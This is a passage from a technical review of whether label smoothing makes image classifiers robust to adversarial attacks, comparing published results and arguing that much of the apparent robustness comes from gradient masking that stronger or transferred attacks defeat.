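Suppose a classifier uses two features with averages of 1 and 0.25 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Equal weights give the highest clean accuracy, 86.8%, and 77.6% accuracy under attack with ε = 0.2. Giving the first feature four times the weight of the second raises accuracy under attack to 79.0% but lowers clean accuracy to 85.4%. In Goibert and Dohmatob's simulations with 10 and 100 features, a classifier trained with a variant of label smoothing put more weight on the features that separate the classes best. It did better under attack than the classifier with the highest clean accuracy, especially when the smoothing was weak. Smoothing can therefore add robustness if it changes which features a network relies on, but the toy problem doesn't establish that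 this happens in deep networks.

Goibert and Dohmatob also argued that smoothing penalises badly misclassified images more heavily, which should push decision boundaries into regions with few images. Standard smoothing does not appear to do this, because when a network is confidently wrong, positive smoothing reduces the gradients that would correct it, as described in the previous section.

### Four ways to soften a label

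The variant in the toy problem is one of three that Goibert and Dohmatob proposed. They write a softened label as

(1 − s) × one-hot label + s × q′

where s is the share of the weight taken from the true class and q′ determines where it goes. The loss then equals the ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty:

s × (z_y − Σ q′_k z_k)

The penalty grows with the gap between the true class's logit and the weighted average of the logits that q′ selects. The four versions differ only in q′:

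- Standard smoothing gives every wrong class an equal share, 1/(K − 1), so it penalises the average margin. It matches the usual formula with α = sK/(K − 1). For ten classes, s = 0.1 corresponds to α ≈ 0.11.
- Adversarial label smoothing gives the whole share to the class with the lowest logit and so penalises the largest margin. Of all labels that leave the true class at least 1 − s, this one produces the highest loss. The method alters only labels and, unlike adversarial training, needs no perturbed images.
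- Boltzmann label smoothing spreads the share over the wrong classes but favours those with low logits: q′_k = exp(−z_k/T) / Σ exp(−z_j/T), where the sum covers the wrong classes. As the temperature T approaches zero it becomes adversarial smoothing, and as T grows it approaches standard smoothing.
- Second-best label smoothing gives the whole share to the wrong class with the highest logit, so it penalises the smallest margin.

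For the dog picture from the first section, with logits of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for deer, s = 0.3 gives these labels:

| Method | Dog | Cat | Deer | Gap penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.50 |
| Adversarial | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 1.73 |
| Second-best | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The labels depend on the network's current logits and change during training, except in standard smoothing. Adversarial smoothing raises whichever wrong class is lowest at the time, so over many steps it should even out the wrong classes much as standard smoothing does. Second-best smoothing instead keeps one wrong class close to the true one. With ten classes and s = 0.1, its loss is lowest when that class has a probability of 0.1, giving a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. Standard smoothing with the same s has an equilibrium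 margin of about 4.4.

### Results on digits and small photographs

Goibert and Dohmatob tested the four methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cut from street photographs. All the attacks were untargeted and had full access to the network. FGSM and BIM had budgets of 0.05, 0.2 and, for some networks, 0.4. The smallest budget, about 13/255, is larger than the commonly used 8/255.

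They also used two attacks that search for small perturbations instead of working within a fixed size limit. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network as linear and moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses an optimiser to keep the perturbation small while raising a wrong class's logit above the true class's.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with s = 0.1 and, for FGSM and BIM, a budget of 0.05.

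| Attack | Hard labels | Standard | Adversarial | Boltzmann | Second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 89.4% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| FGSM | 9.0% | 34.5% | 36.5% | 34.6% | 15.9% |
| BIM | 0.3% | 14.2% | 16.7% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| DeepFool | 3.6% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 3.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.5% | 8.7% | 9.8% | 8.9% | 17.3% |

Standard, adversarial and Boltzmann smoothing gave similar gains, large against FGSM and smaller against BIM. Second-best smoothing was much weaker against both, as one might expect, since it keeps a wrong class close by. It did best against Carlini-Wagner, but Goibert and Dohmatob note that they ran too few iterations of this attack on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and the SVHN network, and that more iterations would have broken the models.

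DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner don't take a perturbation budget as a setting, and the results don't include the size of the perturbations. A large enough change can fool any classifier, so when an image survives an attack with no size limit, the search probably failed or stopped early. On MNIST, a fully connected network's accuracy under DeepFool rose from 2.5% with hard labels to 68.3% with standard smoothing at s = 0.4. A useful comparison would report how far the attack had to move each image.

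The results for larger budgets are even harder to explain as robustness. The next table shows the accuracy of LeNet, a small convolutional network, after standard smoothing, with the smoothing factors converted to α.

| Dataset, attack and budget | Hard labels | α ≈ 0.006 | α ≈ 0.11 | α ≈ 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, 0.2 | 49.8% | 84.0% | 76.4% | 65.6% |
| MNIST, FGSM, 0.4 | 2.2% | 82.3% | 69.9% | 22.9% |
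| MNIST, BIM, 0.2 | 11.4% | 81.7% | 70.0% | 39.8% |
| MNIST, BIM, 0.4 | 0.0% | 81.5% | 68.9% | 16.5% |
| SVHN, FGSM, 0.2 | 0.6% | 35.3% | 31.2% | 19.5% |
| SVHN, BIM, 0.2 | 0.0% | 36.2% | 34.5% | 19.3% |

On MNIST and SVHN, the weakest smoothing gave the highest accuracy in every row. If smaller logits were the reason for the gain, stronger smoothing should have helped more. It did on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, where FGSM accuracy at a budget of 0.05 rose from 25.4% with the weakest smoothing to 38.9% with the strongest.

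BIM also gave unexpected results. With α ≈ 0.006 on MNIST, doubling its perturbation budget from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. On SVHN, BIM left more images correctly classified than FGSM at the two weaker smoothing factors, even though BIM recomputes the gradient at each step. Both results suggest that BIM stopped making progress.

Goibert and Dohmatob interpret these figures more favourably. They compared smoothing with adversarial training on three-step PGD examples and concluded that smoothing was competitive, and better on most networks except against weak FGSM and BIM attacks. For example, under BIM with a budget of 0.2 on SVHN, the adversarially trained network kept 1.4% accuracy and the one smoothed with α ≈ 0.11 kept 34.5%. But they had trained the adversarial network against perturbations of only 0.05, and at that budget the two were nearly equal (41.9%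 and 42.1%). Adversarial training can be expected to fail at four times the budget it was designed for. The smoothed network's high accuracy at 0.2 is more surprising, and an attack that got stuck is a simpler explanation for it than robustness.

### One step and ten steps on face recognition

Struppek and colleagues' experiment allows a cleaner comparison of one-step and iterative attacks. They trained three architectures (ResNet-152, ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-121) on FaceScrub and on CelebA, another face dataset with 10,177 identities, of which they used the 1,000 with the most images. All images were 224 by 224 pixels. They trained each combination of architecture and dataset with α = 0.1, 0 and −0.05, and kept the training images, augmentations, random seeds and other settings the same.

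Struppek and colleagues ran FGSM, BIM and PGD in untargeted and targeted forms, all with a perturbation budget of 8/255. BIM and PGD, which are iterative, took ten steps of 2/255. The researchers also ran a one-pixel attack, which a later section covers along with the results for α = −0.05.

The table compares hard labels (left of each arrow) with α = 0.1 (right). All figures except the clean error are attack success rates, so lower values mean more apparent robustness.

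| Dataset and network | Clean error (%) | Untargeted FGSM (%) | Targeted FGSM (%) | Targeted PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 5.07 → 2.61 | 96.09 → 70.09 | 55.62 → 7.76 | 99.95 → 92.42 |
| FaceScrub, ResNeXt-50 | 4.75 → 2.46 | 97.36 → 59.21 | 52.46 → 6.84 | 100.00 → 83.58 |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-121 | 4.28 → 2.85 | 97.02 → 81.76 | 39.73 → 9.16 | 100.00 → 93.11 |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 12.95 → 4.89 | 98.20 → 97.44 | 31.59 → 17.64 | 100.00 → 99.53 |
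| CelebA, ResNeXt-50 | 12.15 → 4.73 | 96.84 → 94.81 | 28.56 → 11.68 | 100.00 → 98.84 |
| CelebA, DenseNet-121 | 13.95 → 7.12 | 98.57 → 98.67 | 20.01 → 14.02 | 99.90 → 98.04 |

Untargeted PGD and BIM reached 100% success on all twelve networks. Smoothing therefore gave no protection against either attack at this budget, and the FaceScrub images on which untargeted FGSM failed all had adversarial examples within the same limits.

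On CelebA, even the gain against untargeted FGSM almost disappeared. On the ResNet-152, the attack succeeded on about 97.9% of the initially correct images with hard labels and 97.3% with smoothing. Subtracting the clean error instead makes smoothing look harmful, with success rising from 85.25 to 92.55 points above clean error, mainly because the smoothed network classifies more images correctly before the attack. On the FaceScrub ResNet-152, success as a share of initially correct images falls from about 96% to 69% with smoothing, so the difference in clean error doesn't explain that gain.

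The size of the logits doesn't explain the difference between the datasets. With α = 0.1, the equilibrium margin is about 8.5 for FaceScrub's 530 classes and 9.1 for CelebA's 1,000, but untargeted FGSM success on the ResNet-152 fell by 26 points on FaceScrub and by less than one point on CelebA.

Part of the explanation may lie in the direction of the FGSM step. The gradient of the one-hot cross-entropy is

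∇L = −Σ p_i ∇M_i

where the sum covers the wrong classes. FGSM therefore works against all the margins at once, weighting each by the probability of its wrong class. A network trained with hard labels may give most of the remaining probability to a few similar-looking people, and the step then concentrates on them. Positive smoothing encourages equal probabilities for all the wrong classes, so the step divides its effort among hundreds of identities. An iterative attack can recover from this, because one identity may pull ahead after a few steps and gain more weight in the gradient. Squeezing the logits also evens out the weights, so it can make FGSM less effective without removing a single adversarial example.

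This can't be the whole explanation, because targeted FGSM lost even more of its success. The true class still has about 90% of the probability, so the attack's gradient depends mostly on the margin between the true class and the chosen target. Spreading the rest of the probability evenly over the other identities should change the gradient's direction only a little, yet success on the FaceScrub ResNet-152 fell from 55.62% to 7.76%.

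A more likely reason for the targeted result is that the smoothed network is less linear over the range of the attack. If the margins changed at a constant rate, one full step in the best direction would work as well as ten small ones. On this network, targeted PGD beat targeted FGSM by 44 points with hard labels and by 85 points with α = 0.1. Smoothing trains the network to give all images of a person the same logits, so the logits may be fairly flat around each image and change more sharply further away. The gradient at the original image would then be a poor guide to the decision boundary. This is still a hypothesis, because Struppek and colleagues didn't measure how the logits change along the attack's path.

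Smoothing could still provide a little real robustness. A budget of 8/255 may be so large that untargeted PGD succeeds on every image even if smoothing has moved the boundaries somewhat further away. Tests at smaller budgets could reveal this. Targeted PGD's lower success on the smoothed FaceScrub networks may reflect some added robustness, but ten steps may also be too few. BIM, which starts from the original image, did slightly better than PGD on all six smoothed networks, with 93.51% against 92.42% on the FaceScrub ResNet-152. The starting point should matter less once an attack has enough steps to converge, so a longer attack would probably narrow the remaining gap.

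## Why strong positive smoothing stalls iterative attacks

With a smoothing factor of α = 0.1, untargeted PGD and BIM still fooled Struppek and colleagues' face classifiers on every test image. At much higher smoothing factors, iterative attacks can leave most images correctly classified. Fu and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10, but found that the apparent robustness almost disappears if the attack starts from a different point, takes larger steps or uses another network's gradients.

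### Apparent robustness at α = 0.9

Fu and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10, a wide 34-layer network, with different smoothing factors α and attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a step size of 0.8/255. Robust accuracy rose markedly once α exceeded 0.3, peaked at α = 0.9 and then fell. At the peak, the network classified about 75% of test images correctly under attack, compared with 0% when trained with hard labels, and smoothing lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

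Gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy under PGD rose from 0.03% to 34.23%. On MNIST, a network trained with label smoothing kept 99.03% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 0% for one trained on hard labels. But FGSM takes only one step, and Shafahi and colleagues' smoothed MNIST networks misclassified every image under 40-step PGD.

Fu and colleagues used α = 0.9 in all their later tests because it gave the highest accuracy under PGD. Choosing a network this way favours anything that makes PGD fail, whether or not the network is really robust. They therefore ran seven other attacks and compared the results with those of two networks trained on adversarial examples. One used standard adversarial training, and the other used TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness by also keeping the predictions for clean and perturbed images close together.

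The table gives robust accuracy under each attack, with step sizes in units of 1/255. Clean accuracy was 94.74% for the smoothed network, 86.83% for standard adversarial training and 84.92% for TRADES.

| Attack | Steps and size | Restarts | Loss | α = 0.9 | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 of 16 | none | cross-entropy | 67.17% | 56.88% | 64.87% |
| PGD | 10 of 1.6 | none | cross-entropy | 64.01% | 52.32% | 56.12% |
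| PGD | 20 of 0.8 | none | cross-entropy | 74.83% | 51.24% | 55.09% |
| PGD | 40 of 0.4 | none | cross-entropy | 73.15% | 51.14% | 55.89% |
| PGD | 20 of 0.8 | none | margin | 74.10% | 50.73% | 53.69% |
| MultiTargeted | 20 of 0.8 | 18 | margin, one class at a time | 25.02% | 50.34% | 52.55% |
| APGD-CE | 100, automatic | 1 | cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% | 53.15% |
| Output-diversified initialisation | 20 of 0.8 | 20 | margin | 0.15% | 49.13% | 52.71% |

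The two adversarially trained networks stay between 49% and 56% under every iterative attack. The smoothed network looks far better than both under plain PGD but far worse under the last three attacks.

The plain PGD results already suggest a problem with the attack. FGSM, with a single step that clipping cuts to 8 units, fooled the smoothed network on more images than 20-step PGD did. An iterative attack should normally do better, as it did on both adversarially trained networks. Going from 10 to 20 steps also made PGD weaker by almost 11 percentage points. Fu and colleagues halved the step size at the same time, so both versions could travel the same total distance.

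### What the successful attacks change

Replacing the cross-entropy with the margin loss had almost no effect by itself. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, and an attack tries to raise it above zero. Under otherwise identical 20-step PGD, robust accuracy was 74.83% with the cross-entropy and 74.10% with the margin loss.

The MultiTargeted attack also uses a margin, but it targets one wrong class for a whole run before restarting with another. With nine wrong classes, 18 restarts allow two runs per class. The attack succeeds if any run finds an adversarial example. MultiTargeted lowered robust accuracy to 25.02%.

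APGD-CE also uses the cross-entropy loss and a random starting point, but it takes 100 steps and begins with large ones. Robust accuracy fell to 6.86%, so an attack using this loss can find adversarial examples for most images if it moves far enough at the start.

Output-diversified initialisation (ODI) changes the attack's starting point by using randomly weighted logits for the first two steps instead of the usual loss, so each restart moves towards a different kind of output. The attack then continues with the margin loss. After 20 restarts, only 0.15% of images were still classified correctly, compared with 74.10% under the earlier PGD attack, although both attacks used the same step size.

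Fu and colleagues ranked a different starting point as the most effective change, followed by larger steps and then a different loss. Their results don't fully support this order, because the attacks differ in several ways at once. ODI had 20 restarts and APGD-CE had one, and they did not run plain PGD with 20 random restarts, so some of ODI's advantage may come from the number of attempts.

They also designed an attack in which step size and the number of steps could vary separately. For each colour value, let x_min and x_max be the lowest and highest values that the budget and the 0-to-1 colour range allow. The attack writes the perturbed value as

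a = x_min + (x_max − x_min) × ½(tanh w + 1)

and optimises w, which can be any number. Since tanh w always lies between −1 and 1, a always stays within the limits and the attack needs no clipping. It also follows the gradient itself instead of only its sign. With 500 steps, raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.1 made the attack much more effective against the smoothed network but changed little for the adversarially trained ones. At a fixed step size, the smoothed network's accuracy kept falling as the number of steps grew from 50 to 500, while the other two levelled off early. More steps do help, then, provided that each step doesn't shrink in proportion.

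### A start outside the budget

The Carlini-Wagner attack penalises large perturbations instead of clipping them, so it can begin anywhere, even at an image far outside the budget.

Fu and colleagues tested it with an L2 budget, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Their limit was 140/255, or about 0.55. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 would give an L2 size of about 1.74, so these results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The comparison between starting points is still informative:

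| Starting image | α = 0.9 | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.49% | 42.12% | 51.29% |
| Original | 37.83% | 43.14% | 52.73% |

Moving the start changed the adversarially trained networks' accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points, but changed the smoothed network's by 29 points. The budget was the same in both rows, so at least 29% of the test images had adversarial examples that the search missed when it started from the original image. A black image is far from the original but may already be on the wrong side of the decision boundary, in which case the search only has to reduce the distance.

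Many evaluations described as "CW" use PGD with the margin loss instead. This substitute left the network with 74.10% accuracy, compared with 8.49% under the original CW attack. Some of the difference comes from the different norms, but the substitute also lacks the free choice of starting point that made the original attack effective here.

### Perturbations from an ordinary network

In the transfer test, Fu and colleagues crafted perturbations on a network trained with hard labels and applied them to the other three networks, so they needed no gradients from the smoothed network.

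| Attack on the ordinary network | α = 0.9 | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 50.31% | 84.75% | 86.11% |
| PGD | 8.15% | 85.15% | 88.63% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 9.23% | 85.19% | 87.90% |

PGD examples transferred from another network reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.15%, while PGD with full access to its gradients reduced it only to about 75%. A misclassified image counts as an adversarial example however the attacker found it, so adversarial examples exist for at least 86.6% of the test images (clean accuracy minus accuracy under transfer). Direct 20-step PGD found them for only about 20%, so the smoothed network's own gradients must have led the attack away from examples that existed.

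If transferred perturbations fail, that doesn't show the target is robust, because its weak points may just differ from those of the source. Fu and colleagues don't explain why the TRADES network's accuracy under transfer is higher than its reported clean accuracy of 84.92%. This doesn't affect the finding for the smoothed network, which depends only on misclassified images.

Fu and colleagues suggested label smoothing for situations that need a quick, low level of defence, since it adds little computation and resists the most common attacks. Their own transfer test weakens this advice, because an attacker who can train an ordinary classifier on similar data can defeat label smoothing without any special method.

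In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) proposed an attack that uses a second network, the surrogate, to find better directions. It avoids random restarts, long runs and a search for the best step size. They designed it partly to diagnose gradient masking, which they think label smoothing may cause.

### Why the attack goes the wrong way

These failures must come from the direction of the image gradient, not from saturation. At the equilibrium margin for α = 0.9 and ten classes, the true class has a probability of only 0.19, so the one-hot cross-entropy still has a large gradient with respect to the logits. A small but nonzero image gradient wouldn't slow PGD down anyway, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign.

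The gradient formula from the previous section shows what that direction is. Written with logits instead of margins, for true class y and wrong classes j, it is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ p_j ∇z_j

At the equilibrium, the gradient becomes −0.81∇z_y + 0.09 Σ ∇z_j. The measured ranges in an earlier section suggest that a trained network's logits add up to about zero, so raising the true class's logit lowers the sum of the others by the same amount. If this also holds near the image, Σ ∇z_j is roughly −∇z_y and the gradient reduces to −0.9∇z_y. The attack then lowers the true class's logit without any information about which wrong class would be easiest to reach.

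Iteration does little to correct this when the logits are small. Suppose one wrong class's logit is 3 higher than the others during an attack on an ordinary network. The softmax gives that class about 20 times as much weight as each of the others, so the attack concentrates on it. If strong smoothing shrinks the gap to 0.5, the class gets only about 1.6 times as much weight. Fu and colleagues did not publish this calculation, but it offers one reason why α = 0.9 stalls cross-entropy attacks that succeed at α = 0.1. However, PGD with the margin loss did no better, even though it always pushes the leading wrong class, whatever the size of the logits. When the wrong classes are nearly tied, the leader may change from step to step, or the true class's logit may misdirect that attack too.

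#### Local optima near the image

Fu and colleagues conclude that smoothing makes gradient-based attacks settle at a poor local optimum, where no small step improves the loss although a better point exists elsewhere. They illustrate this with an image reduced to a single number x. The attack moves x in the direction that lowers the true class's logit, but there is no decision boundary within the budget on that side. In their illustration, smoothing narrows the range of the logits and moves the boundaries further apart, so fewer of them fall within the budget.

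If this account is right, large steps, distant starting points and restarts should all help, because each can carry the attack past the local optimum. The choice of loss should matter less. The results match both predictions. The sketch is less convincing about the boundaries, because the transfer test found one within the budget for almost every image, and a smaller range of logits doesn't move the boundaries by itself.

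Fu and colleagues write that they "have not found out the reason why label smoothing brings these changes" and that they know of no efficient attack designed for smoothed networks.

#### One term drowns out the other

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang et al., 2020) examines the two terms of the margin loss separately. An attack can raise the highest wrong-class logit or lower the true-class logit. If the gradients of the two terms point in different directions and one is much larger, their sum points mostly in the direction of the larger one, even if the smaller one leads to an adversarial example.

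In a one-dimensional example, the input x starts at 0 and can move anywhere between −2 and 2. Moving right lowers the true class's logit quickly and the wrong class's slowly. The attack goes right and reaches 2, where the classifier is still correct. Moving left would have fooled the classifier. This looks like a mistake at first because it raises the true class's logit, but the wrong class's logit eventually overtakes it.

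To measure the imbalance, Ma and colleagues split the colour values on which the two terms disagree into two groups, according to which term is stronger. They add up the sizes of the combined gradient in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. A ratio of 1 means that neither term dominates. A high ratio suggests that an attack may have overestimated robustness, but it doesn't show by how much, partly because the ratio can change once the attack begins.

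The margin decomposition attack runs in two stages. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it optimizes only one of the two terms in the margin loss, switching terms at each restart. It then uses the full loss. In each stage, the step size starts at twice the perturbation budget and gradually shrinks.

Ma and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with and without label smoothing, using a smoothing parameter of 0.5:

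| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Label smoothing | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |

Smoothing raised the imbalance ratio sharply. The proposed explanation is that smoothing encourages equal outputs for all the wrong classes, which shrinks the gradients of those logits and leaves the true class's gradient dominant. The softmax calculation above suggests something similar for the cross-entropy.

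If the theory is right, attacking the wrong-class logit alone should work better than attacking the full margin. Ma and colleagues confirmed this on four adversarially trained networks with strong imbalance, three of which used label smoothing, but they don't report the same comparison for the ordinary smoothed network. Margin decomposition succeeded on that network, but it also uses large steps and restarts, so separating the terms may not have been necessary. On Fu and colleagues' network, APGD-CE came close to the same result without separating the terms.

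Fu and colleagues thought the claim that imbalanced gradients explain everything was too absolute. They also objected that an early version of the work didn't explain how smoothing causes the imbalance. The later version proposes a mechanism, though it is inferred from the imbalance ratios and the attack results.

Random restarts should help little if the same term dominates throughout the perturbation budget. On the four imbalanced networks, PGD with 400 steps and 100 restarts still left between 56% and 71% accuracy on 1,000 test images, while margin decomposition left 39% to 45% on the test set. Perturbations transferred from ordinary networks succeeded on only 9% to 11% of images. This differs from Fu and colleagues' result, probably because adversarial training had given these networks some real robustness. A failed transfer attack therefore can't rule out imbalanced gradients.

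#### A surface with many peaks

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) studied two methods that keep the logits small, though neither is label smoothing. Logit squeezing adds a penalty for large logits to the training loss, and clean logit pairing encourages similar logits for pairs of unperturbed images. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the training images for both methods.

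Plots of the loss around individual images, made along two random directions, show that the surface an attack tries to climb can contain many local maxima for networks trained with logit squeezing or logit pairing. If these maxima stop an attack, its success should depend heavily on where it starts, and with enough random restarts it should eventually reach the top.

Mosbach and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images from each dataset, with budgets of 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracy for logit squeezing and for standard adversarial training.

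| Dataset and PGD attack | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 40 steps of 2.55 | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| MNIST, 200 steps of 50 | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| MNIST, 200 steps of 50, 10,000 restarts | 5.0% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 steps of 2 | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 400 steps of 4 | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 400 steps of 4, 100 restarts | 1.7% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, squeezing looked better than adversarial training under the default attack but worse under the strongest attack. For some MNIST images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example, so an evaluation with ten or twenty restarts could easily miss those examples.

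SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at many nearby points, left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy, far above the 5.0% that PGD eventually reached. SPSA needs no access to gradients, but it still climbs the same loss surface and can get stuck on the same peaks, so a weak result from such an attack is poor evidence against gradient masking.

The three explanations overlap. Imbalance concerns the direction of a step, while local optima and multiple peaks concern where the attack ends up, so a dominant term could lead an attack to a local optimum. Two tests on the α = 0.9 network would help to distinguish them. Multiple peaks would be more likely if small-step PGD succeeded with many random restarts, and imbalance would be more likely if small-step PGD on the wrong-class logit alone succeeded without restarts. Neither Fu and colleagues nor Ma and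 colleagues report these tests for that network.

### Can smoothing and noise replace adversarial training?

Shafahi and colleagues claimed that label smoothing or logit squeezing could match or exceed adversarial training if the training images also contained Gaussian noise. They argued that smoothing flattens the network's response only at the training images, and that adding noise extends this effect to nearby images that an attack might reach. In their measurements on MNIST, the combination shrank the gradient gap between the logits much more than either method alone and made the remaining gradients point in more similar directions.

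The table gives the accuracy of WideResNet-28-10, trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, on clean images and under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The noise level is the standard deviation in units of 1/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.95, noise 20 | 92.88% | 43.00% | 41.29% |
| α = 0.95, noise 30 | 90.70% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
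| α = 0.8, noise 30, longer training | 90.23% | 43.51% | 42.96% |
| Logit squeezing, noise 20 | 92.68% | 52.55% | 48.78% |
| Logit squeezing, noise 30 | 90.49% | 52.30% | 49.73% |
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

The best smoothed result under the cross-entropy, 53.93%, was 8 percentage points above adversarial training. Adversarial training also took more computation, which Shafahi and colleagues estimated as equal to 640,000 ordinary iterations, compared with 160,000 for most of the networks in the table.

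Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021), in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, disputed the claim and concluded that Gaussian noise with label smoothing does not make a network more robust. Robust networks tend to have loss surfaces with little curvature, and they used this observation to measure both the strength of adversarial examples and the robustness of the model. They also used black-box attacks, which don't need the target's gradients, to identify networks whose gradients give an attack no useful guidance. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a reduced version of ImageNet, the performance of some false defences dropped by up to 32% compared with earlier evaluation measures. That figure is the largest drop among several defences, so the drop for smoothing with noise may have been smaller.

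Shafahi and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Criticism of the work began before the retest. Li (2020) records in his reading notes, *Adversarial Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, that the work was withdrawn from ICLR 2019 and that reviewers had offered evidence of possible gradient masking. He thought the reviewers were unfair and overconfident.

Shafahi and colleagues' own results weaken the claim for label smoothing. An attacker can choose the loss, so the lower of the two PGD accuracies is the better measure of robustness. One network had 53.93% accuracy when the attack used the cross-entropy loss, but 40.68% when it used the margin loss. None of the 15 smoothed CIFAR-10 networks they tested kept more than 42.96% accuracy under both losses, while adversarial training kept 45.84%.

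Logit squeezing held up better at 20 steps, so Shafahi and colleagues chose a squeezed network for their masking checks. Nine random restarts of the cross-entropy attack lowered its accuracy from 52.3% to 49.86%. With the margin loss, extending the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy from 49.73% to 40.94%. Accuracy fell to zero when the attack could change the image without limit, which they took as evidence that PGD was working properly. This check rules out only severe masking, because masking can make attacks fail within a small budget even if they succeed with a very large one. They didn't report the same checks for a smoothed network.

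They also reported that a smoothed network kept over 73% accuracy against transferred PGD, compared with 64% for adversarial training. But the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, whereas Fu and colleagues' successful transfer attack used an ordinary one. Noise may also make transferred attacks fail without adding much robustness to direct attacks. On MNIST, one of Shafahi and colleagues' networks trained with noise and hard labels kept 89.44% accuracy under PGD transferred from an ordinary network, but only 11.24% when PGD used the gradients of the network under attack.

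## Negative smoothing against gradient attacks

Unlike positive smoothing, which holds the logits close together, negative smoothing keeps pushing them apart. Yet in Struppek and colleagues' face-recognition experiment, negative smoothing gave by far the lowest success rates for untargeted attacks. With α = −0.05, untargeted FGSM, BIM and PGD failed on most images for five of the six networks. Targeted BIM and PGD, with the same budget and number of steps, succeeded on most images for all six, so the untargeted and targeted success rates can't both be good measures of robustness.

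### Untargeted attacks

The table compares hard labels (left of each arrow) with α = −0.05 (right). The attack settings match the earlier comparison with α = 0.1. The last column gives PGD's success above clean error for the negatively smoothed networks, in percentage points.

| Dataset and network | Clean error (%) | FGSM (%) | BIM (%) | PGD (%) | PGD above clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
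| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 5.07 → 8.55 | 96.09 → 13.38 | 100.00 → 13.44 | 100.00 → 13.94 | 5.39 |
| FaceScrub, ResNeXt-50 | 4.75 → 7.60 | 97.36 → 11.17 | 100.00 → 11.11 | 100.00 → 11.38 | 3.78 |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-121 | 4.28 → 7.87 | 97.02 → 31.84 | 100.00 → 32.15 | 100.00 → 32.74 | 24.87 |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 12.95 → 16.41 | 98.20 → 28.13 | 100.00 → 28.16 | 100.00 → 30.16 | 13.75 |
| CelebA, ResNeXt-50 | 12.15 → 15.21 | 96.84 → 23.20 | 100.00 → 23.34 | 100.00 → 24.40 | 9.19 |
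| CelebA, DenseNet-121 | 13.95 → 13.52 | 98.57 → 67.48 | 100.00 → 68.18 | 100.00 → 68.54 | 55.02 |

On the FaceScrub ResNet-152, each of the three attacks succeeded on 13% to 14% of images, compared with 96% to 100% with hard labels. The network misclassifies 8.55% of the images without an attack, and these probably count as successes. If so, PGD raised the error by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 95 points with hard labels.

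Negative smoothing was least effective on the CelebA DenseNet-121, where PGD still succeeded on 68.54% of images, 55 percentage points above the clean error. This was also the only network that was slightly more accurate with negative smoothing than with hard labels. Struppek and colleagues don't explain why this network differs. Since a negative factor doesn't determine how large the margins become, it may have changed this network less than the others.

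BIM takes nine more steps than FGSM, but its success rate was within 0.7 points of FGSM's on every negatively smoothed network, and slightly lower on the FaceScrub ResNeXt-50. With hard labels, the extra steps raised the success rate to 100%. PGD's success rate was 0.3 to 2 points higher than BIM's on all six negatively smoothed networks. On five of them, its random start added more than BIM's extra steps did. When an iterative attack gains almost nothing from iterating, the gradient probably no longer gives it a useful direction, as seemed to happen to PGD on Fu and colleagues' network with α = 0.9.

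### Targeted attacks on the same networks

The next table shows the results for targeted attacks, again with the hard-label result on the left of each arrow. The last column repeats the untargeted PGD results for α = −0.05.

| Dataset and network | Targeted FGSM (%) | Targeted BIM (%) | Targeted PGD (%) | Untargeted PGD, α = −0.05 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 55.62 → 22.60 | 99.97 → 98.89 | 99.95 → 98.52 | 13.94 |
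| FaceScrub, ResNeXt-50 | 52.46 → 24.00 | 99.97 → 99.74 | 100.00 → 99.55 | 11.38 |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-121 | 39.73 → 18.72 | 100.00 → 88.52 | 100.00 → 86.17 | 32.74 |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 31.59 → 8.16 | 99.97 → 93.81 | 100.00 → 92.08 | 30.16 |
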